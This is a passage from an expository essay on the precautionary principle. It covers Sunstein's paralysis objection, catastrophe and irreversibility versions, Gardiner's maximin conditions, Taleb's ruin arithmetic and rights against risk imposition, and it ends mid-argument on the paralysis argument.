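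| New risk | Accidents and radioactive waste | Nothing, because coal smoke is an old risk | Ban favoured |
| Imposed risk, ignoring what others do after a ban | Accidents and radioactive waste | Nothing, because the government burns no coal | Ban favoured |

A filter by kind treats a harm the same way whichever option causes it. Under the irreversibility baseline, for example, a permanently uninhabitable valley counts the same whether a reactor or a rising sea is responsible. Such a filter separates the options only if they differ in the relevant respect, and someone has to check whether they do. Sunstein (2010), in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, shows how often they may not. France's environmental charter calls for precaution where damage could seriously and irreversibly affect the environment, and his list of activities that might meet this description includes both nuclear power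 and fossil-fuel power stations.

Applying the catastrophe baseline requires more facts and a definition of catastrophe. A reactor accident might kill many people at once, while coal smoke kills people one at a time over years, so whether the smoke counts depends on whether a catastrophe has to be a single event. One country's extra coal may also add too little warming to push the climate past any threshold. If only human extinction counts as a catastrophe, the filter would permit both options, because neither a reactor accident nor the extra coal is likely to cause it.

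Under a filter by source such as the novelty baseline, by contrast, the analyst needs to know only that reactors are newer than coal. A ban on reactors would still be preferred if coal killed a hundred times as many people, because the deaths from coal would not count. The answer would reverse for a country that had relied on reactors for sixty years and was considering its first coal plant.

Imposed risk is less straightforward, since a coal plant also endangers its neighbours without asking them. The filter favours a ban only if the government is not responsible for what electricity companies do afterwards. If their smoke counts against the ban, both options impose risks and the filter no longer separates them. The result therefore depends mainly on a rule about responsibility that the word "imposed" does not express.

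A filter that selects dangers by their source therefore needs a defence beyond the fact that it avoids paralysis, because many arbitrary filters would do that too. For example, a rule that counted only the dangers of coal would clearly favour keeping the reactors. The defence might be moral, such as that people who create a danger owe something to those they expose to it, or evidential, such as Hansson's argument that untried things produce more surprises.

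Many statements of the principle already contain several filters. Applegate, in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, says that the principle is at its core about harm caused by people, and that it reflects a judgment that unreviewed new technologies will cause novel, severe and irreversible harm. Severity and irreversibility describe the harm, while human action and new technology describe its source. A defender who uses such a formulation can avoid forbidding every option, but has to say which of these features separates permitted options from forbidden ones in a particular case.

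### Why the principle seems to give guidance

If the strong version forbids everything, Sunstein has to explain why people think it tells them what to do. He answers that they consider only some of the risks, without noticing, and he traces this to five habits of thought.

Loss aversion makes a loss feel worse than a gain of the same size feels good. People therefore pay more attention to what a new drug might do to them than to the cure they would miss without it. Sunstein also asks his readers to choose between a certain loss of $20 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs slightly less on average ($19.80), but most people would take the certain loss. This preference explains why people buy insurance and why voters may want protection against unlikely disasters. But a government can't use it to decide which disaster to insure against when a precaution against one could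 cause another.

Loss aversion often goes together with a belief that nature is benign. Someone who thinks danger comes mostly from human intervention will worry about pesticides such as DDT and overlook the malaria that DDT helps to control. The availability heuristic, the tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, draws attention to plane crashes and away from heat waves.

People also neglect probability when they can picture a frightening outcome. Sunstein's example is the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, when many residents took precautions out of proportion to the danger. Some drove more as a result, which probably increased their own risk. He calls the remaining habit system neglect, a failure to consider an intervention's side effects. After the Chernobyl disaster, the Soviet Union relocated about 400,000 people. Sunstein cites a radiation specialist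 who thought the authorities should have compared the harm they were preventing with the anxiety, depression and suicides the move might cause.

Psychologists and economists had tested some of these tendencies before he wrote. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave several hundred students questionnaires about hypothetical decisions. One question asked how they would invest money inherited from a great-uncle, with a choice of shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a riskier one, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students were told the inheritance was in cash. Others were told that much of it was already in one of these investments and that switching would cost almost nothing. Across the questionnaire, students tended to choose an option more often when it was presented as the existing arrangement.

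The four investments were the same in every version, so differences in their prospects can't explain the shift. The experiment supports the idea that people favor existing arrangements for reasons unrelated to their merits. But the choices were hypothetical, and the inheritance question was about personal finance, not about whether to expose other people to danger.

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron came closer to that problem in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate a child. Anyone who wanted only to minimise the chance of death should have accepted any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants gave a figure well below that, and the average among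 the reluctant ones was about 5. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000 and leave the child with a flu risk of 10 in 10,000.

Ritov and Baron's result fits the explanation that people judge harm from an action more severely than harm from a failure to act. It does not show that this tendency always favours precaution, because the vaccine was the precaution and participants were reluctant to take it. The tendency favours leaving things alone, whether or not that means regulating, so it could make an official slow to approve a risky drug and also slow to order a risky vaccination campaign.

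The experiment also doesn't settle whether the participants were making a mistake. Some people think that killing a child is worse than letting a child die, and would still say so after seeing the figures. Sunstein's explanation has a similar limit. If people fear new technologies because they have a sentimental view of nature, their fear is poor evidence of danger. But Hansson's reason for treating novelty as a warning sign doesn't depend on why other people are wary of it. The psychology weakens the argument that a baseline must be right because it feels natural, but not other arguments for that baseline.

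Sunstein considers a more practical defence of the principle, that biases also work against precaution. Officials may neglect dangers that lie beyond the next election, and people tend to be unrealistically optimistic about their own risks. A principle that favours precaution might correct for these biases. Sunstein agrees that this sometimes leads to good results, but he replies that the principle can only correct a bias if it favours one side, and in the nuclear case there are environmental dangers on both sides.

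### Randall's reply

The economist Alan Randall, in *Risk and Precaution*, rejects the view of precaution that the charge of paralysis depends on. He reserves the principle for extraordinary risks and for situations of uncertainty or gross ignorance, and leaves ordinary risks to standard methods. One of his examples is PCBs, industrial chemicals that showed signs of toxicity in the 1930s. Manufacturers kept producing them with few restraints until the 1970s, and the United States has since spent more than $50 billion cleaning up contaminated sites.

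According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall thinks Sunstein relies on two unstated assumptions. One is that any risk triggers the principle, although most formulations mention serious harm. The other is that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. The encyclopedia cites the European Environment Agency's case histories as evidence that they are not. But the agency included only hazards that regulators missed, so its cases can't establish how often the risks are unequal in general. That is a question for later studies of what happened when governments restricted technologies.

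The complaint about triggers is partly right, and Sunstein exempts weak versions such as the Rio declaration from his attack. Few legal texts go as far as the strong version he attacks, but some influential campaigners did. He quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that some activities should stop "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". A European conference on the seas also declared that if the worst case was serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop an activity.

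Limiting the principle to severe dangers also helps less than Randall's reply suggests, because it gives guidance only where one option carries a severe danger and another does not. PCBs may have been such a case, if manufacturers had tolerable replacements, but the choice between nuclear power and coal is not obviously one.

The complaint about balance does not answer the formal argument, which does not assume that the risks are equal. If one option might kill ten people and another ten thousand, the strong version forbids both, because it does not compare them. Its failure to recommend either option is worse when the risks are unequal, since there is then a clear reason to prefer one. A defender can use that reason only by giving up the strong version and comparing the dangers on each side. Sunstein had already allowed for this when he wrote that one might invoke the principle against global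 warming because the risks of warming are far greater than those of cutting emissions, but he regarded that as a "refashioning" of the principle.

Randall accepts the refashioning and still calls the result precaution. According to the encyclopedia, he agrees that guarding against one harm should not increase the overall threat people face. Sunstein later made a similar proposal, "prudent precaution", which takes uncertain risks seriously, weighs them against the risks of the remedy, and balances costs and benefits. It also gives special attention to irreversible and potentially catastrophic harm, which restores two of the filters by kind.

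## 2002 to 2014: precaution only against irreversible or catastrophic harm

Before Sunstein gave catastrophic harm a special place, the philosopher Neil Manson had argued that limiting precaution to catastrophic harm cannot work by itself. In a 2002 article on the three-part structure of precautionary principles, he combined the gravest harm with the weakest demand for evidence and called the result the "catastrophe principle". It requires precautions against any activity that could possibly lead to catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell explain that "possibly" covers everything that people's knowledge doesn't rule out.

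People also can't rule out that the precaution itself would cause a catastrophe. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, repeats Manson's example of a government that cuts greenhouse gas emissions to prevent disastrous warming. The cuts might cause a worldwide depression, which might bring militarist regimes to power, which might start a nuclear war. Each step is conceivable, so the catastrophe principle counts against both cutting emissions and continuing them.

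Sunstein's charge of paralysis relied on cases with some evidence of harm on both sides, such as reactor accidents and coal smoke. It left room for exceptions such as removing the handle of the Broad Street pump, which had no comparable evidence against it. Manson's objection allows no exceptions, because someone can always imagine a chain of events leading from removing the handle to a global catastrophe. Limiting the principle to precautions that could not themselves cause a catastrophe wouldn't help, since no precaution would qualify.

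### Pascal and the many gods

Manson's objection has the same structure as a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that self-interest gives everyone a reason to try to believe in God. If God exists, belief brings eternal bliss and unbelief may bring eternal suffering. If God does not exist, the believer has lost little more than the time spent at church. Pascal thought the bet was worth making however small the chance that God exists.

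The usual reply to Pascal is that other gods are possible too. Turner and Hartzell describe one who rewards people for proportioning their beliefs to the evidence and severely punishes those who believe to avoid future harm. If that god might exist, taking Pascal's bet also risks eternal suffering. In Manson's parallel, believing corresponds to cutting emissions, and the god who punishes prudent believers corresponds to the depression that ends in nuclear war.

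Even if some gods are much less likely than others, likelihood can't break the tie when the stakes are infinite, because a one-in-two chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a one-in-a-billion chance. Pascal's argument and the catastrophe principle were also attractive because they seemed to work without any estimate of likelihood, and relying on one would remove that advantage. Rendall cites an example by the philosopher Alan Hájek, in which someone ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger. This person might still end up believing in God, so even the hamburger has infinite expected value.

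Manson's objection therefore defeats any precautionary principle that applies whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. Defenders can avoid the objection by requiring more than a mere possibility, or by weighing the possible catastrophes on each side instead of forbidding every option that might lead to one.

### Sunstein's two restricted principles

Sunstein mostly chose to weigh them. Between 2005 and 2007 he proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle and a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Under the first, regulators should pay extra to keep the option of preventing a harm later if it would be irreversible and they don't know how likely or how large it is. This advice is based on quasi-option value. For global warming, it supports spending more on emission cuts now than the expected damage alone would justify.

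In the mildest version of the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, officials must calculate the expected loss from an unlikely disaster and take the result seriously. A 1-in-100,000 chance of 100 million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, yet people often treat such a chance as zero. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to lose in fires. In the strongest version, officials facing deep uncertainty may choose the option that removes the worst outcome, but Sunstein confined this version to narrow circumstances. In every version, officials must also consider whether the precaution itself could cause a catastrophe.

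Like quasi-option value, both principles give extra weight to certain harms without forbidding every option. Except in the strongest version, they also need probability estimates, as quasi-option value does, even though precaution was supposed to work without them.

The principle for irreversible harm also has an older problem, which is that governments can't recover the money they spend on emission controls. About ten years earlier, Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, had analysed the conflict this creates for pollutants that accumulate. A government that expects to learn more has a reason to emit less now, because the damage may be permanent, but also a reason to invest less in pollution control, because the equipment may turn out to be useless.

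To see how the two reasons compete, suppose a government can spend 10 now on replacing its coal plants, or wait ten years for scientists to find out whether the climate is highly sensitive to carbon dioxide. There is a one in two chance that it is. If so, emissions during the wait do permanent damage of 14, and the government then spends 10 on replacing the plants anyway, for a total of 24. Otherwise it spends nothing and suffers no damage. Waiting therefore costs 12 on average, so acting now is cheaper. But if the permanent damage is 6, the total falls to 16 and waiting costs 8 on average, which makes it the better choice.

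Kolstad's second paper of that year, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), applied the analysis to greenhouse gases in a model of economic growth. It found no significant effect from the build-up of the gases and a small one from sunk control costs. Although carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, a country that has emitted too much can often make up for it by emitting less later. Permanence limits its choices only if the news is so bad that it would like to take gas back out of the atmosphere. The finding is a reason not to assume that irreversibility always favours early action, but it does not settle what to do about a climate catastrophe, where the news could be that bad.

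"Irreversible" also has no agreed meaning, as Manson complained in a 2007 article on its use in writing about precaution and sustainable development. In a strict physical sense, every change is irreversible, as when coal burns to smoke and ash. In a looser sense, logging is reversible if the forest regrows in three centuries, though nobody alive when it was cut would see it recover. Whether a loss is reversible also depends on what people want back, since replanting may restore the timber and shade but not a beetle species that lived only in that forest.

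If one person's death counts as irreversible harm, then approving a dangerous drug and delaying a good one both trigger precaution, and limiting precaution to irreversible harm no longer distinguishes between them. Most defenders would therefore add that the loss must be very large. That excludes many such cases, but the size threshold then matters more than whether the harm is reversible.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

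The philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead required more than a bare possibility of harm to justify precaution. His 2006 proposal starts from maximin, a rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin uses no probabilities, so it suits deep uncertainty, and it gives priority to avoiding disaster.

However, maximin is much too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a choice between two alternatives whose results depend on which of two scenarios comes true. Higher numbers are better.

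| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Alternative 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin picks the first alternative, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If scenario 1 were 99 percent likely, the second alternative would be worth 14.9 on average and the first only 6.99. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who followed maximin consistently could never cross a street, since a car might hit them.

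Gardiner's answer was to restrict maximin to situations in which it makes sense. Three of his four conditions come from the political philosopher John Rawls, who had used them in his theory of justice. Gardiner added the last:

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
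- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are "realistic", meaning that only credible threats count.

According to the encyclopedia, the economist Jonathan Aldred takes the second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. The guaranteed minimum must also be something people can live with.

Gardiner's conditions rule out using maximin in cases like Hansson's dying lake. On Hansson's figures, the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm that iron acetate does to land animals as −5. The worst outcome is −17 if people add the chemical and −12 if they don't, so maximin supports his advice against adding it. But the minimum that maximin guarantees is a dead lake, and the gain above that minimum is a living one, which people presumably care about too much for the conditions to hold.

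Manson's objection fails against the restricted rule because that rule considers only realistic outcomes. We have well-understood physical reasons to think that high emissions could cause severe warming, while the route from emission cuts to nuclear war depends on a series of guesses. Once a credibility test excludes the war, the worst outcome of cutting emissions is much milder, and maximin can rank the two options. The same test excludes being hit by a car in Harsanyi's street-crossing example when the road is visibly empty.

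But Gardiner did not define "realistic". He assumed that some suitable standard exists, which leaves regulators without a way to settle borderline cases. Turner and Hartzell point out that if people must know a great deal about a threat before it counts, the principle stops applying to the uncertain cases it was meant for. For example, damage to the ozone layer would have failed any test of realism in the 1930s.

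When both options could realistically lead to unacceptable outcomes, Gardiner's rule gives no guidance, because maximin can no longer guarantee an acceptable minimum. This is still an improvement on the catastrophe principle, which would contradict itself by forbidding both options.

Gardiner thought the conditions matched people's judgments about clear cases of precaution, such as buying insurance. He thought they also helped explain disagreement about global warming, because both sides could accept the rule and still disagree about whether its conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable. A critic who believes emission cuts would keep poor countries poor could deny that people care little about the gains those countries would give up.

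Insurance is an imperfect example because insurers have good statistics on house fires, so the condition that nobody knows the odds is not clearly met. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes: people who can't assign precise probabilities may reasonably assume unfavourable ones, and people may reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds. Gardiner's conditions rely on the first reason, while a homeowner who buys insurance at a known price seems moved by the second. Insurance also lacks the feature that makes precaution hard, which is that a precaution can itself cause the kind of harm it is meant to guard against.

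*There is no core to precaution* (2009) describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that together they match people's judgments better than Gardiner's rule does. It also denies that anyone can rank these practices from weak to strong. This is a problem for the claim that one rule is central to all precaution. But a defender of Gardiner could give up that claim and still recommend maximin wherever his conditions hold.

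### Taleb and the arithmetic of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use probability theory to address catastrophe. They propose that an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to the public should not go ahead until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. This rule resembles the strong version of the principle, but it applies only to risks of ruin, meaning total and irreversible loss across a whole system. Their main examples are human extinction and the end of all life on the planet.

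They borrow the idea from insurance mathematics, where a gambler who has lost everything can't return to the table. Suppose each of a series of gambles carries a probability p of ruin, independently of the others. The chance of ruin at some point in n gambles is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in ten thousand, the total grows as follows.

| Number of gambles | Chance of ruin at some point |
|---|---|
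| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Someone who approves the first gamble because it looks harmless will approve the next for the same reason. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. This is a good objection to officials who assess dangerous technologies one at a time and never add up the risks.

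The conclusion is stronger than the arithmetic supports, though. Ruin becomes nearly certain only if the gambles continue and their risks don't shrink fast enough. If each gamble were half as risky as the one before, the total risk would never exceed 0.02 percent. People could also limit the total risk to, say, 1 percent, which would allow 100 of the gambles in the table. Staying within that limit would require careful accounting but no general ban.

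Taleb and colleagues also give an argument that would apply even to a single gamble. They measure harm by adding up the destruction for as long as it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite. Any chance of infinite harm outweighs every finite benefit, so cost-benefit analysis no longer applies.

To decide which dangers count as ruin, Taleb and colleagues distinguish local from systemic harm. Local harm stays where it starts, leaving survivors elsewhere who can learn from it. Systemic harm spreads through connections, as the financial crisis of 2008 spread from bank to bank. Connected systems also tend to have fat tails, so a single event can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth is fat-tailed because one person can own more than the poorest two billion combined, whereas heart attacks are thin-tailed because no single day could account for 99 percent of a year's total.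 Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only where harm is both systemic and fat-tailed.

By this test, they leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A reactor accident can be terrible, but it is local, and scientists have studied the risks extensively. Only very large amounts of nuclear power would fall under the principle. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because the plants can crossbreed with wild relatives and spread irreversibly, and because farmers grow them over vast areas. In 2014 these crops made up almost 90 percent of American maize and 94 percent of soybeans.

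But a modified gene could spread to every continent and do nothing worse than make some weeds hard to kill. For their principle to cover modified crops, Taleb and colleagues need to show a credible way the crops could ruin the food supply or human health worldwide. They reasonably point to the dangers of planting a single crop over large areas and to gaps in safety testing. But much of their case is that scientists can't rule out a global disaster, which is close to the bare possibility that Manson had shown to be too weak a trigger.

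Critics had said that precaution leads to paralysis, since nothing is completely safe and a consistent believer in it would stay at home. Taleb and colleagues reply that pedestrians look before they cross a road, and that one pedestrian's mistake doesn't kill everyone else. Trial and error can continue as long as the errors stay local, because other people learn from them. This reasoning excludes most of the daily risks that critics list, just as Gardiner's conditions do, and it also excludes vaccines and limited use of antibiotics.

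### When ruin lies on both sides

The road example doesn't help when the precaution might also lead to ruin. The nearest case that Taleb and colleagues discuss is the claim that the world may face famine without genetically modified crops. They compare making this claim to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that hunger comes mainly from bad economic and agricultural policy, and that there are safer remedies. The United States was turning more than 40 percent of its maize crop into ethanol, and by their figures that maize could have fed two-thirds of a billion people. For vitamin A deficiency, which the modified "golden rice" was supposed to relieve, they suggest adding ordinary vitamin supplements to food.

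This is a good reply when a safe alternative exists, because it adds a third option that carries neither danger. It doesn't help us choose when there is no such option.

For that situation they offer a rule of thumb called *via negativa*, which is to remove the source of a danger instead of adding something to counteract it. They argue that additions to a complex system have unpredictable side effects, which may create the very risk people wanted to avoid. The rule would favour burning less coal over spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If a war or pandemic interrupted the spraying, the warming it had held back could return quickly, when society was already in trouble.

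*Via negativa* resembles a baseline that favours the status quo before human intervention. Taleb and colleagues support it by arguing that the Earth has come through trillions of natural variations over three billion years, whereas new technologies have no such record. The Earth's record is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had not survived, however good or bad the odds were. The rule also classifies options by whether they add or remove something, which is no guide to their danger when people already depend on the thing being removed. For example, removing synthetic fertiliser from world farming all at once could cause a famine, which is the kind of harm precaution is supposed to prevent.

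Treating ruin as infinitely bad makes the problem worse. If cutting emissions and not cutting them both have some chance of ending in extinction, both have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses can't favour either. Pascal's wager has the same problem if some possible gods punish believers. Critics made the same complaint about the economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 argument that a small chance of ten or even twenty degrees of warming could dominate a cost-benefit analysis. Econlib, an economics website, quotes the writer Ronald Bailey asking why nobody had applied this reasoning to the chance that bad government policy would wreck civilisation.

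Rendall replies that extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so probabilities still matter. Both high emissions and emission cuts could conceivably leave humanity permanently impoverished, but high emissions are much more likely to do so, because scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet. A small difference in probability can then justify a large precaution.

He illustrates the reasoning with fire insurance. One adviser says that a house has a 1-in-10,000 chance of burning down this year, and another says 1 in 1,000. The owner thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the first adviser is right. Weighting the two estimates accordingly gives a 0.046 percent chance of a fire. If the insurance would be worth $500,000 after a fire, it is worth about $230 a year, so the owner should buy it at $200. Most of that value comes from the second adviser's estimate, even though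 the second adviser is probably wrong.

This is a more persuasive case for taking catastrophe seriously than one that relies on infinity, because it allows that precaution could also lead to catastrophe. It also gives up part of what Taleb and colleagues wanted, a way to rule out dangerous actions without estimating probabilities. Rendall would keep a simple ban on gambling with humanity's survival as a rule of thumb for threats that have a well-supported mechanism. He doubts there are many, and names climate change and nuclear war.

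Even such a ban can't settle a choice in which refusing the gamble is also dangerous. Suppose humanity faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction each century from a natural hazard, and a new technology would remove the hazard but carry a one-time 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction. Over five centuries, refusing the technology is safer, with a total risk of about 0.05 percent against 0.1 percent. Over fifty centuries, the natural hazard adds up to about 0.5 percent, and refusing is five times as dangerous. Taleb and colleagues argued against new technologies on the grounds that small risks accumulate, but over this longer period the same reasoning favours the technology, unless engineers can make it safer within the next few centuries.

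## 2003 to 2021: precaution only against risks imposed on others

The comparison between a natural hazard and a technology that would remove it treated every chance of extinction alike. Many people would object that the two dangers differ morally, because nobody would be to blame if a natural hazard wiped out humanity, but the people who built the technology would be to blame for a disaster it caused. If causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, the risks of acting and of holding back no longer cancel out. Defenders of precaution then have a moral reason to give priority to imposed risks, however familiar or reversible the harm is.

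### Causing harm and letting it happen

The philosopher Philippa Foot described a driver hurrying to rescue five people from the incoming tide. The only route fast enough is a narrow path, and a walker on it can't get out of the way. Most people think the driver must not run over the walker, even though the five will drown.

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019; final version 2021) uses two principles to explain this judgment. The *doctrine of doing and allowing* holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. But a driver who carries on also does good, by saving five lives. As the philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out, the judgment therefore needs a second principle, that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for giving others an equal benefit.

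In 2007, Stephen John applied this thinking to public policy by ranking a government's duty not to harm above its duty to do good. Suppose that spraying a swamp with insecticide would fatally poison ten villagers but save fifty from malaria. John's ranking counts against spraying, because spraying would kill people, whereas leaving the swamp alone would let people die. If the ranking had no exceptions, it would also rule out any public vaccination campaign with rare fatal side effects. Munthe counts John among the philosophers who leave room for comparing the risks of different options, so it is fairer to read John as giving harm extra weight.

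The distinction is harder to apply when the government only gives permission. An agency that licenses a dangerous drug lets a company do harm, but if it refuses to license a good drug, it stops a company from helping patients, which seems worse than failing to help them itself. Similarly, someone who doesn't throw a rope to a drowning swimmer lets the swimmer die, but someone who stops another person from throwing one comes closer to killing. So the distinction may favour approving the drug if officials apply it to their own conduct, and it favours caution only if they apply it to the company's conduct.

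In *Regulating from Nowhere* (2010), the law professor Douglas Kysar defended precaution by appealing to the responsibility of the political community making the decision. He objected that cost-benefit analysis asks officials to view their own government's conduct from outside, as if a death it caused and a death it failed to prevent were interchangeable. His argument gives a country some reason to worry more about accidents at its own reactors than about coal that other countries burn, but it leaves open whether smoke from the country's own power companies counts against a ban on reactors.

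Christian Munthe's 2011 book on the ethics of risk shifted attention from harm to the quality of the decision. Munthe holds that precaution and the lack of it both have moral drawbacks. A responsible decision balances these and takes account of whether the people deciding could have improved their information first. Suppose two officials approve the same pesticide on the same evidence, but only one could have ordered a cheap test beforehand. That official acted less responsibly, even if the pesticide turns out to be harmless. Quasi-option value also favours waiting for information, but only as far as the information is likely to lead to better results, whereas Munthe treats deciding on needlessly poor information as a fault in itself.

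Munthe says a plausible precautionary principle "must not systematically ban all options", and his own theory meets this condition because it weighs risks on both sides. But it gives much less definite guidance than a baseline would. Munthe acknowledges in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification* (2015), a review of Steel's book, that his theory could justify giving up quite a lot or quite little for the sake of precaution, depending on many factors.

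### Hansson's right not to be exposed to risk

Sven Ove Hansson made a more definite proposal in 2003. He argued that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk through the actions of others, though other considerations can sometimes override it. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) explains the proposal with a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. The manager can instead release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Releasing it would kill ten people on average, so a manager who wanted to minimise expected deaths would send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse, because sending him in would be unfair and violate his rights.

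It is hard to say when the right can be overridden. Hansson works through five rules, each meant to correct a fault in the one before. The table applies them to driving and to a factory whose smoke slightly endangers nearby villagers who don't use its products.

| People may expose someone to a risk only if ... | Driving | The factory |
|---|---|---|
| a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | Allowed | Allowed if customers gain enough |
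| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | Forbidden, since strangers' trips don't help her | Forbidden |
| it meets the previous rule, or several people share the same risk and she gains from the arrangement | Allowed, because she may drive too | Forbidden |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | Allowed | Allowed if she gains from risks that others bear |
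| that system is also equitable | Allowed if she gets a fair share of the advantages | Allowed on the same condition |

The fourth rule can allow the factory because people exchange different risks. The villagers may use goods from a distant factory, whose neighbours use what the village factory makes. Hansson added the requirement of equity because a society could otherwise give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

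This is an attractive way to think about driving, where the risks are well known and most people both create and bear them. It also requires defenders of a risky project to explain why a particular villager should accept the danger, not just point to a large total benefit.

The rule gives less guidance on unfamiliar technologies, because nobody can tell whether a villager gains overall without some idea of how large the danger is. Whether she has an "advantage" also depends on the alternative she is compared against. She might be better off than she would be outside society but worse off than if the factory had filters. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and leaves "equitable" to be specified.

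The rule can also forbid every option. If a city's reactor and its coal plant would both endanger the same poor district and mainly supply richer ones, neither belongs to an equitable system. The city could satisfy the rule by sharing the benefits more fairly, for example by giving the district free electricity, but until then the rule provides no basis for choosing which plant to run.

### Toast and Russian roulette

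Without the exception for fair systems, a right against risk would forbid most of ordinary life. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff made this "problem of paralysis" the starting point of their 2012 survey of the ethics of risk. Sunstein had found paralysis in a rule for regulators, but here it affects private individuals, even at home. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) gives the example of a person making toast, who creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbour.

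Asking the neighbours for consent would not help much. Hansson points out that if everyone had to agree, neighbours could veto each other's driving and coal fires. The problem is worse for dangers that could reach everybody, such as those from advanced AI. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. But more and less cautious people might agree to different things, and Hansson thinks nobody has shown that they would converge.

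Limiting the right to risks above a certain size seems simpler and would exclude toast, but the philosopher Robert Nozick saw that this fits badly with the rest of the theory. People who believe in strict property rights think that stealing even a penny violates them. If there is no minimum size for a theft, it is unclear why there should be one for a risk.

One of Smith's two further objections starts from a threshold of 1 in 500,000. Someone picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which is loaded, with a single bullet. He points the revolver at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing the man is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, yet pulling the trigger seems clearly to violate his rights.

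The other objection concerns risks spread over many people. Suppose dumping a toxic chemical in a pond gives the one neighbour who shares it a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious exposure, while dumping it in a river gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between these figures, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person downstream is seriously exposed is about 63 percent. A regulator who used such a threshold would encourage companies to spread their pollution over more people, for example by building taller chimneys.

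The philosopher David McCarthy responds by dropping the threshold and allowing people to infringe rights for a good enough reason. Someone who suddenly falls ill may take a stranger's medicine to stay alive, even though the stranger has a right to it. Likewise, making toast infringes the neighbour's right but is permissible. This avoids paralysis and gives the right result for the river. Smith objects that a right counts for little if a wish for toast can outweigh it. It is also unclear why that wish doesn't justify firing the revolver if someone offers a slice in return. Smith's own solution depends on how abnormal a harmful outcome would be rather than how probable it is. That may distinguish making toast from firing a revolver, but it is harder to apply to a new technology whose normal behaviour nobody knows yet.

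Even a good threshold would be hard to apply. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, imagines a country where people walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and 365 walks end in serious harm. The average risk is one in a million per hour, but an owner usually can't work out the risk of walking a particular pit bull on a particular route. Burri concludes that moral rules should not depend on the exact size of the risk that an individual imposes. Developers of an untested technology are in a much worse position than dog owners to estimate the risk they impose, because they have no record of millions of past uses.

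*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm that exceeds what people could realistically repair. This rule depends less on probability estimates, but it has the same problem as the irreversibility baseline when both options threaten permanent losses.

### The paralysis argument

Toast is a problem mainly for strict rights. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen's argument also applies to milder views, on which harming people is only somewhat worse than failing to benefit them. It starts with how easily people change who will be born. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can determine which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a single trip has a significant chance of changing who is conceived.

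A child who would not otherwise have existed will grow up, delay more people and change more conceptions. Many of the new people will drive. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in a thousand are fatal, so each additional driver has roughly a 1 percent chance of being in a fatal accident. Over the centuries, the trip to the supermarket may cause hundreds or thousands of deaths. It will also prevent deaths, because other dangerous drivers will never be born, and nobody has reason to expect it to cause more deaths than it prevents, or to prevent more than it causes.

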